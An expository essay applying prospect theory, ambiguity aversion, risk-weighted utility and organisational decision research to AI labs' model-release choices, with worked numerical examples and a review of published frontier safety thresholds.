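People often count gains and losses from the status quo, but Tversky and Kahneman say that the reference point may also come from social norms, expectations or aspirations, whether or not these are realistic. They describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. If he counts from the money now in his pocket, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. If he counts from what he had that morning, he will end the day either even or $150 down, and he is more likely to take the bet. Bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

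A lab could be in a similar position. In this hypothetical example, it can ship a model now, which brings 100 units with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, or delay and get 45 for certain. Leave catastrophes aside, and suppose that its leaders choose as the median student did in 1992. If they count from 0, the scores are

V(delay) = 45^0.88 ≈ 28.5

V(ship) = w⁺(0.4) × 100^0.88 ≈ 0.370 × 57.54 ≈ 21.3

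and they delay. Now suppose that a rival ships first. The lab's own payoffs stay exactly as they were, but its leaders regard the lead as theirs and count from the 100 that they expected it to bring. Delaying has become a certain loss of 55, and shipping a 60% chance of losing 100 and a 40% chance of losing nothing:

V(delay) = −2.25 × 55^0.88 ≈ −76.5

V(ship) = −2.25 × w⁻(0.6) × 100^0.88 ≈ −2.25 × 0.518 × 57.54 ≈ −67.1

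Shipping now has the better score, so the choice reverses.

This reversal comes mostly from the weighting function, which shrinks a 60% chance of losing everything to a weight of 52%. With the curved value function and ordinary probabilities, delay would still win narrowly. Loss aversion has no effect on the reversal, because neither option can bring a gain when the leaders count from 100, so the factor of 2.25 multiplies both scores and cancels out. It does matter at reference points between 0 and 100. If the leaders count from 45, delay scores 0 and shipping about −20.6, because a possible loss of 45 then outweighs a possible gain of 55. The leaders switch to shipping only when the reference point passes about 77.

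A lab that maximizes expected utility over final outcomes can't reverse its choice in this way. It ends up with 45 if it delays, and with 100 or 0 if it ships, whatever reference point its leaders use. If u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, shipping has an expected utility of 0.4 and delaying has u(45), so the lab should ship if u(45) is below 0.4 and delay if it is above.

A rival's release could also change the payoffs. If delay were now worth only 20 because customers were leaving, a lab that maximised expected utility might also switch to shipping. So an observer who sees a lab speed up after a rival's release can't tell from that alone whether its leaders have moved their reference point or correctly noticed that delay is now worth less.

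The observer also needs evidence of the reference point from before the decision, such as internal targets or what the leaders had promised investors. Tversky and Kahneman admit that they have no formal theory of how people frame a choice. An observer who picks the reference point afterwards can explain shipping by setting it at 100 and delay by setting it at 0, and so has predicted neither. The parameters are uncertain as well, since they come from students choosing between modest sums, and executives or whole organisations may behave differently.

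### How well the findings have held up

Many famous results in psychology have failed to replicate. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated 17 of the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with the sums converted into current local money. The 1979 argument rests on 13 contrasts between pairs of questions, and 12 of them replicated in the combined data.

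However, when Ruggeri and colleagues analyzed each question in each country separately, 77% of the effects were weaker than in 1979. The choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, which had split 65 to 35, now split almost evenly. This explains the one contrast that failed to replicate, because people who have no preference between two gains have no preference to reverse when the gains become losses.

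The reflection effect was the least reliable, appearing in 73% of tests across contrasts and countries. The other effects appeared in all 19 countries. They include the finding closest to the shipping example, in which choices reverse between people who imagine starting with 1,000 and people who imagine starting with 2,000.

Ruggeri and colleagues also counted how many choices each theory could explain. Prospect theory could explain 91% and expected utility theory about 44%. This comparison favors prospect theory because it is more flexible, and any choice that fits expected utility also fits some version of it. The share of choices that only prospect theory could explain, 47%, is more informative. It is large, but low enough that a forecaster who expects every person to show every effect will often be wrong.

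None of the 17 questions offers a chance of both winning and losing, so the replication can't confirm the loss-aversion factor of 2.25. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) later found that subjects gave losses between 1.5 and nearly 2 times the weight of gains, which is weaker loss aversion than in 1992.

### Is it about risk at all?

Oprea mainly wanted to find out whether these patterns have anything to do with risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 with $25 each and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, a subject received the contents of one box picked at random, so this set gave her a 90% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, she received the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Valuing a mirror takes only arithmetic, so attitudes to risk are irrelevant and any answer except $22.50 for this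 set is a mistake.

The 184 people in the main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued sets in which few boxes held money and undervalued sets in which most did, and with losses they did the opposite. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People whose valuations were far from the average payoff in one version tended to be far from it in the other, with a correlation of 0.68. If the patterns come from feelings about risk, people should show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of subjects did.

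Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when an option is hard to value. He thinks people avoid the effort of working out the problem and make a rough guess instead. Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. With university students and stakes five times as high, the patterns in mirrors weakened. The fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

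Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and argue that the experiment confused subjects. On multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors pay, 75% of subjects made at least one error. The remaining 25% largely valued mirrors at their true worth and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. If these subjects could work out a mirror's average payoff, they could presumably have done the same for a lottery, so their lottery choices are hard to attribute to an inability to do the calculation.

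One of the critics explains on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose someone doesn't understand the task and picks an answer at random from a scale that runs up to $25. For a 10% chance of $25, the average payoff is $2.50 and most of the scale lies above it, so she will probably answer too high. For a 90% chance, she will probably answer too low. Many subjects seem to have answered in roughly this way. 21% of them valued some option above one that was plainly better, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among subjects who made no errors on the comprehension questions, the figure was 12.4%.

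This problem doesn't arise when people choose between two options, as in most of the 1979 questions, because random answers then push the results towards an even split. The evidence from such choices conflicts. George Wu, another of the critics, ran an experiment of this kind and found that people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently, according to Data Colada. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

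Oprea replied in 2025 that some of the criticisms refute claims he never made and do not undermine his argument that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In his shorter reply to Data Colada, he denied wanting to replace prospect theory with complexity. Prospect theory has always been descriptive, he wrote, and researchers have long been ambivalent about what exactly it describes. The debate over methods continued when Lucia and Sprenger (2026) examined the assumptions behind each method and re-evaluated the evidence on risk-taking in light of its limitations.

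The dispute matters less for forecasting choices than for changing them, since a predictable mistake is as useful to a forecaster as a predictable taste. A clearer table of payoffs might help the lab in the shipping example if its leaders switch because they haven't worked the problem through, but it won't help much if they truly can't bear to fall short of 100. Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979 that stating a decision in terms of final assets is perhaps the most effective way to stop people gambling to avoid losses. For the lab, that would mean writing down 45 for delay, and 100 or 0 for shipping, before anyone mentions the lead.

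## When a departure from expected utility is not a mistake

Writing down the final outcomes helps people who would change their choice once they saw it plainly. But *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes problems in which many reasonable people break Savage's axioms deliberately and don't want to change their choice.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before drawing one ball, a player chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

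| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people prefer A to B and D to C. They would rather bet on the 30 balls they know are red than on black, and would rather bet on the 60 they know are black or yellow than on red or yellow.

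Suppose such a player has a definite probability b for black. Red has probability 1/3, so yellow must have 2/3 − b. Let winning $100 have a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0. Bet A is then worth 1/3 and bet B is worth b, so if she prefers A,

b < 1/3

Bet C wins on red or yellow and is worth 1 − b, while D is worth 2/3. If she prefers D, then 2/3 > 1 − b, and so

b > 1/3

No number satisfies both conditions. Her attitude to money can't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs. She has broken the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, yellow should not affect either choice, because it pays the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. An observer who tried to measure her beliefs by Ramsey's method would conclude from the first choice that she thinks black is less likely than red, and from the second that she thinks it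 is more likely.

Ellsberg put these bets to leading economists and statisticians and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa, who later helped devise the example of Ms Jones, tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Savage, who had corrected his answer to Allais's problem, broke the axioms here and kept his answer.

Ellsberg suggested that in such cases people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without actually expecting the worst. His rule takes the expected utility at the player's best estimate and the lowest expected utility that the evidence allows, and averages them according to her confidence c in the estimate:

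V = c × (best-estimate value) + (1 − c) × (lowest value)

If c is 1/2 and her best estimate is that black and yellow are equally common, B is worth 1/6 and C is worth 1/2. A and D involve no ambiguity, so they keep their values of 1/3 and 2/3, and she prefers A to B and D to C.

The same rule changes the earlier release decision, in which a release gained 100 or lost 2,000, delay was worth 50, and the staff put the chance of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%. If their best estimate is 1%, the release is worth 79 at that estimate and −5 at the worst one. Ellsberg's rule gives

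V(release) = 79c − 5(1 − c) = 84c − 5

which is more than 50 only if c is above about 0.65. Two labs with the same estimate and the same stakes can therefore choose differently because one trusts its tests more. An observer who assumed that both maximise expected utility would wrongly infer that the lab that delayed puts the chance of a catastrophe above 2.4%.

### The case for avoiding ambiguity

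A person is offered bets on three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better, but not which one. She has no reason to favour either player in any match, so if she must give a probability that a particular player will win, she will say 50% each time. It still seems sensible for her to bet only on the first match. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin used this example to argue that people may care about how much evidence supports a probability as well as the probability itself.

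Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) went further in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* They argue that someone without relevant information can only choose a probability arbitrarily, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. On their view, rationality requires a compromise between internal coherence and justification. A safety team that settles on a probability of 1.3% because the board wants a single figure may be coherent, but it can't justify choosing 1.3% over 3%.

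*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper by Gilboa and other economists, gives two standards for choosing without a single probability. It is objectively rational to choose one option over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the admissible range. It is subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the range is at least as high as the other's. With a range of 0.1% to 5%, neither release nor delay is objectively rational for the lab, but delay is subjectively rational because its lowest expected utility is 50, compared with −5 for release. If further tests narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 2%, release would have an expected utility of at least 58 throughout, compared with 50 for delay, and nobody who accepted the range and the stakes could reasonably object to it.

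The weakness of choosing by the lowest expected utility is that the decision depends entirely on the most pessimistic figure in the range. One researcher who insists on including 5% can block the release even if forty colleagues think the figure absurd. Ellsberg's rule reduces this problem by giving weight to the best estimate, but someone still has to decide which figures belong in the range.

Raiffa defended Savage's theory by adding a fair coin toss to the bets. Under one option, the player gets bet A on heads and bet D on tails. Under the other, she gets B on heads and C on tails. Someone with the usual preferences likes A better than B and D better than C, so she likes the first option better however the coin lands, and it seems that she should prefer it before the toss. But whatever colour the ball turns out to be, each option wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both options therefore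 give an even chance of $100, and there is no reason to pay a cent to swap one for the other.

Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem, and he was partly right. The coin cancels out the ambiguity only until it lands. But a player who gives this reply has to accept that she is indifferent before the toss and certain to have a preference after it, whichever side comes up. Savage never published a full reply to Ellsberg. In private letters he admitted the criticism might be partly true, but he didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic assumptions. Gilboa and Schmeidler published axioms for the lowest-expected-utility rule in 1989, eighteen years after Savage died.

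### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Even someone with precise probabilities may object to expected utility. Two people might each prefer one cup of coffee to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Under expected utility theory, both preferences imply that the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false for the person who would enjoy both equally.

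Matthew Rabin proved that this way of explaining caution also has absurd consequences. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. She must then also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

Buchak argues that people may decide for themselves how much weight to give to the worse possibilities, just as they have their own utilities and degrees of belief. Her theory is easiest to follow from a second way of calculating expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. Start with the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a lab that releases its model is sure of at least −2,000 and has a 99% chance of doing 2,100 better:

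EU(release) = −2,000 + 0.99 × 2,100 = 79

Buchak replaces the 0.99 with r(0.99), where r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. A cautious agent might square the probability, so that r(0.99) is about 0.98:

REU(release) = −2,000 + 0.9801 × 2,100 ≈ 58

Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the release is still better than delay, which is worth 50. But if the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the release's risk-weighted value falls to about 17, less than that of delay, although its expected utility is 58. The highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe drops from 2.4% to about 1.2%. Prospect theory also transforms probabilities, but only to describe how people choose, whereas Buchak holds that a rational agent may choose this way.

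The most common objection is that such agents are inconsistent over time. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.75%, and a free test is equally likely to prove the model harmless or to be inconclusive, which would raise the chance to 1.5%. Before the test, the cautious lab values a plan to release whatever the result at about 69 and a plan to release only if the test clears the model at 62.5, so it plans to release either way. But if the test is inconclusive, the lab values releasing at only about 37, which is less than delaying, so it delays.

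Leaders who foresee this would rather release at once, for a value of about 69, than run the test and end up with the plan worth 62.5. They would give up about 6 units of value to avoid the test. A lab that maximised expected utility would release after either result, so it would gain nothing from the test but would have no reason to avoid it.

The cautious lab could try to commit in advance to releasing after an inconclusive test, but it would then be releasing a model it had come to prefer holding back. Or its leaders could insist that the test really does make them worse off, since it gives them an even chance of settling for 50. Both replies are coherent, but the result is uncomfortable for anyone who recommends the theory to AI labs as a way of being careful.

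### Simple rules and scarce data

Ellsberg's and Buchak's theories require more of a decision maker than expected utility does, because they add a range of probabilities or a risk function. Business managers can rarely apply even expected utility. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, point out that a homeowner buying hurricane insurance can use statistics, but that every financial crisis is different. A strategist may also be unable to list all the ways events could unfold, and finding options worth considering may be a large part of the job.

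Herbert Simon made these limits the starting point of his theory of bounded rationality in the 1950s. He thought that rational behaviour depends both on the problem a person faces and on what she can know and calculate. Someone selling a house can't compare all the offers that might ever arrive, but she can set a price that would satisfy her, accept the first offer that reaches it, and lower the price if none does. Simon called this satisficing. She could try to calculate how long to keep searching, but that calculation also takes time and needs information she may not have.

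Simon treats a simple rule as a reasonable substitute for a calculation that people can't perform. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can also give better results than a complicated method. A complicated method requires estimating many quantities, and with little data those estimates reflect accidents of the sample as well as lasting patterns. A simple rule avoids this error by ignoring most of the data. Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it.

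One of his favourite examples is dividing money equally among the available investments. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of financial data. None of the 14 consistently beat it on data they hadn't already used. They calculated that the standard method of optimising a portfolio would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal division among 25 assets.

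Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington answered a year later that optimised portfolios had done badly because the estimates of future returns used only five or ten years of history. With longer records, or even rough but plausible guesses, optimised portfolios did better than equal division. The original result also doesn't refute expected utility theory, because an investor who dislikes risk and knows nothing that distinguishes one asset from another maximises expected utility by dividing her money equally.

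Labs also have scarce data and use fixed rules such as safety thresholds. But an investor can test a rule on decades of past prices, and there is no such record for testing a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Scarce data make an elaborate calculation more likely to fail, but they don't show that any particular simple rule will work.

Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony recommend treating decision theory as a dialogue between a theorist and a manager. The theorist can sometimes calculate the answer. When she can't, she can still question the manager's reasoning, which may be enough to improve it. They reject both the view that people can never think as the theory requires and the view that intuition works well enough without it.

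### Do psychologists need a norm?

Elqayam and Evans want psychologists to stop measuring thought against a norm altogether. They call the practice normativism and object to it partly because psychologists often have several norms to choose from. In Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards marked A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they would turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on the back. Logically they need the A and the 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. Most people turn over the A and the 3, or only the A.

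For decades psychologists counted this as an error. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater treated the task as gathering evidence about a whole population of cards. If As and 3s are rare, turning over the 3 is likely to be more informative than turning over the 7. So whether the answer is a mistake or sensible depends on the norm used to judge it. Elqayam and Evans also complain that researchers who start from a norm tend to ask whether people got the right answer and neglect how they reached it.

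Among the commentaries published with their article, Ulrike Hahn's *Why rational norms are indispensable* answers them most directly. Hahn argues that researchers need norms to understand behaviour, including the processes behind it, and that using them for this doesn't involve inferring an "ought" from an "is". Vision scientists, for example, calculate how well an ideal observer could detect a faint light from the information that reaches the eye, and compare this with how well people do. They use any gap to work out where to look for a limit in the eye or brain, without concluding that people ought to see better.

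Hahn's argument justifies keeping the norm as a research tool, but it doesn't remove the problem of conflicting norms, because the ideal observer is a useful comparison only if the scientist has described the task correctly. Researchers disagree about how to describe the task in Wason's experiment.

### When researchers may call a choice biased

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best response in principle. Participants need to know their options, what might be true of the world, how the researchers will score each result, and either the relevant probabilities or enough to calculate them. The best response is the one with the highest expected score given that information, so someone who takes an umbrella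 because of a forecast hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

Their example is an experiment in which an AI model helps people decide whether to book flights. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or refuse one that is on time. They know the model is 80% accurate, but not how many flights are late. When people who see explanations of the model's predictions follow its wrong advice more often, the researchers conclude that explanations make people rely on AI too much.

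The right choice depends on the missing figure, the share of flights that are late. Suppose the model correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a flight will be late. If one flight in ten is late, the chance that this one will be is only 31%, and a participant should book despite the warning. If half of all flights are late, the chance is 80%, and she should not book. Participants who guess differently about the airline will make different choices, so the researchers can't tell whether a poor choice came from a bad guess or from bad reasoning.

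When participants do have the information, researchers can begin to locate an error. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways performance can suffer: a person may start from the wrong probabilities, misread the display, fail to revise her beliefs correctly, or choose badly given what she believes. She may also have misunderstood the task, which Oprea's critics say happened in his experiment with boxes.

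The three researchers examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best response, 7 in every condition and 3 in some. Another 4 reported too little detail to tell. An earlier draft, which Hullman described in a blog post, put the count at 6 of 35. At least 25 of the 39 studies also used one scoring rule to judge answers and a different one to determine participants' rewards. The experiments outside those 10 studies didn't establish that people reasoned badly, though they may well have.

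Hullman argues that experimenters who leave information out to make a task more realistic don't recreate the real task, because people bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment from those they have in life.

Hullman finds many faults in accusations of irrationality but defended the standard itself in an October 2025 blog post, *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*. The objection that people don't obey the axioms, Hullman writes, confuses the theory's normative use with its descriptive one. As a benchmark, the theory shows how well an ideal decision maker could have done, which helps researchers understand where and why people fall short. Anyone who evaluates a decision assumes a goal and a set of options, and a formal model makes those assumptions visible. Hullman suggests trying several utility functions when people disagree about the right one. If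 there is no way to say what would count as a good result, Hullman argues, people should stop evaluating the decision rather than give up the theory and evaluate it anyway.

### Applying the test to a release decision

Hullman and colleagues designed their test for experiments, in which a researcher writes the problem and can supply whatever is missing. No researcher writes the problem for a lab's release decision, so an outsider who wants to call the decision biased has to reconstruct the problem from what the lab's leaders knew at the time, including their options besides releasing and delaying.

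A passed safety test is hard to interpret without knowing how often the test catches dangerous models. Suppose a lab's leaders start with a 2% chance that their model would cause a catastrophe, and the model passes a test that never raises false alarms. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If it catches only half, the chance falls to about 1%. When a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20,000 units, release is justified only if the chance is below about 0.25%, so the same result supports release with the better test and delay with the weaker one. The leaders may not know how good the test is, and an outsider is likely to know even less.

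The scoring rule is usually in dispute as well. An evaluator who counts harm to everyone may reject a release that was the best response for directors who counted only the company's losses. Her criticism is then moral, and the directors haven't miscalculated.

Outsiders can therefore seldom show that a release was biased by comparing it with a best response. That doesn't make the release a good decision, and other criticisms need less information. If leaders reverse their decision when someone describes the same risks in different words, they are inconsistent whatever their utilities are. Sometimes rough figures are also enough. If a lab's own staff put the chance of a catastrophe between 3% and 5%, and everyone agrees that a catastrophe would mean a loss of at least 2,000 units and that delay is worth 50, then a release is worth at most 37, and the leaders had enough information to see that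 they should wait.

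## How organisations decide: targets, rules and safety thresholds

Unlike most participants in prospect theory experiments, decision-makers at a lab have years of experience, discuss decisions with colleagues, and work under rules the company wrote in advance. Any of these differences could bring their choices closer to what expected utility theory prescribes, so findings about individuals may not apply to labs.

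### Professionals, politicians and groups

Experience doesn't reliably remove the departures. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) gave 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 students nine rounds of the same bet. Each round, participants staked as much of a fixed allowance as they chose. The bet won two and a half times the stake with probability 1/3 and otherwise lost it, for an average profit of a sixth of the stake. Some participants chose a stake and saw the result every round, while others chose one stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

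Someone who watches every round sees a loss two times in three. Over three rounds with equal stakes, she ends up behind only if she loses all three, which happens about 30% of the time. Loss-averse people should therefore bet more when they see results less often. The students did, staking about 51% of their allowance when they saw results often and 62% when they saw them less often. The traders showed a stronger version of the same pattern, staking about 45% and 75%.

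The traders were playing for a few dollars a round, far less than they handled at work. Pope and Schweitzer (2011) avoided this weakness in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* by analysing more than 2.5 million putts from professional tournaments. A golfer's prize depends on her total strokes and is unaffected by par, the number of strokes a good player should need for a hole. Yet golfers holed putts for par about two percentage points more often than similar putts for one under par, apparently because they saw a score over par as a loss and took more care to avoid it. Par is printed on the scorecard, so Pope and Schweitzer could not have picked the reference point afterwards.

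Elected politicians resemble lab leaders more closely, since they decide on other people's behalf and answer for the results. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave hypothetical decisions to more than 400 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and compared their answers with the public's. The politicians' willingness to take a risk changed with how the options were worded, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. They were also more inclined than the public to continue a project because money had already been spent on it. But each politician answered alone, without the advisers and colleagues who would normally influence the decision.

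Working in groups helps people avoid some mistakes. In *Individual and Group Decision Making under Risk*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2007) used problems in which one option was definitely worse, though it took some thought to see why. Groups chose the worse option less often than individuals did, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Matthias Sutter gave teams of three a betting task like the traders'. The teams bet more than individuals did, but they still bet less when they saw every result.

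Groups are less help when nobody can demonstrate the right answer. In 1961 James Stoner asked people what chance of success they would want before advising someone to take a risk, such as leaving a secure job. After a discussion, groups generally settled for a lower chance than their members had wanted individually. Later experimenters found that discussion could also make groups more cautious, and that it tended to push them further in the direction they already leaned. So colleagues at a lab may well catch an arithmetical error in a risk estimate, but if they are discussing whether the chance of a catastrophe is nearer 1% or 3%, they may only make each other more confident.

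### Targets, search and procedures

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March built on Simon's idea of bounded rationality and treated a firm as a coalition of people with different aims. Its members rarely agree on how to weigh profit against sales or quality, so they set a separate target for each, which Cyert and March called an aspiration level, and work on whichever target they are missing.

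Targets move with experience. Cyert and March proposed that

new target = a × old target + b × own last result + c × comparable firms' last result

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1. This gives an observer something that prospect theory lacks, a way to work out a reference point before the decision. In the earlier shipping example, the leaders switched from a certain 45 to the gamble on 100 once their reference point passed about 77. Suppose they start with a target of 45 and keep getting 45, while a rival gets 100 each time, and that the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Their target rises to 67, then 75.8, then 79.3. They would delay after the rival's first two successes and ship after its third. No one has estimated such weights for an AI lab, but with a record of a lab's internal targets, somebody could.

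Firms that meet their targets have little reason to look for better options. When a firm misses a target, managers start searching, first near the problem and near what the firm already does. *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (Greve, 1998) found a similar pattern among American radio stations, which became less likely to change their format as their audience share rose relative to their own past share or that of comparable stations.

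Most of the time, staff follow procedures. At a department store that Cyert and March studied, the buyer priced ordinary new stock by dividing its cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $3 sold for $4.95. The buyer didn't estimate demand. With this rule, Cyert and March predicted 188 out of 197 prices to the cent. An economist with an as-if model could still argue that the store had arrived at a profitable markup, but the rule alone was enough to forecast the next price.

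March and Zur Shapira examined how managers think about risk in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987). They drew on Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives, and on a larger study of Canadian and American executives by MacCrimmon and Donald Wehrung. About 80% of Shapira's executives considered only bad outcomes when thinking about risk, and just over half regarded uncertainty as part of risk. They paid more attention to how much they could lose than to how likely they were to lose it, and many saw no point in reducing a risk to one number.

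March and Shapira also described managers as shifting their attention between two reference points, the target and the level at which the firm might not survive. A manager slightly below target takes risks to reach it, while one who is thinking about survival may become very cautious or, if the position looks hopeless, gamble. A lab that is behind a rival and short of money could therefore take more risks or fewer, depending on which reference point its leaders have in mind.

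The executives didn't see themselves as gamblers, because they thought they could change the odds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that developers' choices determine how large the risk is. Expected utility theory can accommodate this by treating "release with better safeguards" as a further option with its own probabilities, but someone still has to estimate how much the safeguards help. March and Shapira thought that managers' confidence in their control came partly from past successes, which could have been luck.

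### Three safety thresholds

Labs' safety frameworks are procedures in Cyert and March's sense, except that the labs wrote them for events that nobody has experienced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve had defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

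The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI measures this with automated tests and, where it needs more evidence, with expert probing or trials in which people attempt relevant tasks. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, who decide. If they conclude that the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI must have suitable security while developing it and may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

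Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, sets a critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches the level. A warning leads to a response plan, and before general release of a model at the critical level, the company must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The definition of the level includes expected harm but not expected benefit, so it covers only half of an expected utility calculation.

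Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for automated research and development that concerns the speed of AI progress. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company can also reach it if the rate of progress doubles, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

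The threshold is met when the company judges that it observes or expects such a doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had written in a document about its newest model that this model probably hadn't met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

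Crossing this threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic says it will pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It will also publish risk reports on this work, reviewed by at least one outside expert. It recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, but doesn't promise to meet it alone. Under that standard, developers at this level should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team of users, or a malicious employee with full access, would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe.

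### Why use a threshold?

Expected utility also produced a threshold in the earlier release decision. With 100 to gain, 2,000 to lose and delay worth 50, release was the better choice only if the chance of a catastrophe was below 2.4%. That limit changes with the benefits, unlike a safety threshold, which stays the same until someone rewrites it.

Suppose the lab has a rule never to release a model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance is 2% and delay has a utility of 0, release has an expected utility of 58, so the rule forbids the better option. If the chance is 0.8% and delay has a utility of 90, release has an expected utility of about 83, so the rule permits release even though waiting is better. Real frameworks differ even more from the expected-utility calculation because they mostly refer to what a model can do, and someone has to infer the chance of harm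 from that.

Risk managers have long worked in both ways. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast ISO 31000, a general international standard that covers opportunities as well as harms, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that covers only harm to people. They prefer the safety standard for advanced AI. Anthropic's policy now combines the two approaches by setting thresholds and also requiring each risk report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

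A lab might reasonably choose a threshold that ignores benefits because it doesn't trust the calculation its leaders will make later. With a rival about to release, for example, the leaders might halve every estimate of risk, so that a 4% chance of catastrophe looks like 2%. They would then release the model expecting 58 units, when the true expected value is 16 and waiting would yield 50. A rule that holds the model back gains the lab 34 units. If the same rule also holds back some models with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the lab loses 29 units each time. On these figures, the lab gains from binding itself if more than about 46% of the models it holds back have the 4% risk. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 20,000 units instead of 2,000, the lab would be right to hold back both kinds.

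Such a rule can also change what happens inside the company. In the post announcing its February 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its earlier rules had worked as a "forcing function". To meet its own standard for guarding against chemical and biological weapons, it had developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers. Expected utility theory doesn't account for this benefit, because an ideal agent doesn't need a deadline to do what it already has reason to do. Cyert and March would have expected it, because they argued that firms search for solutions when they miss a target.

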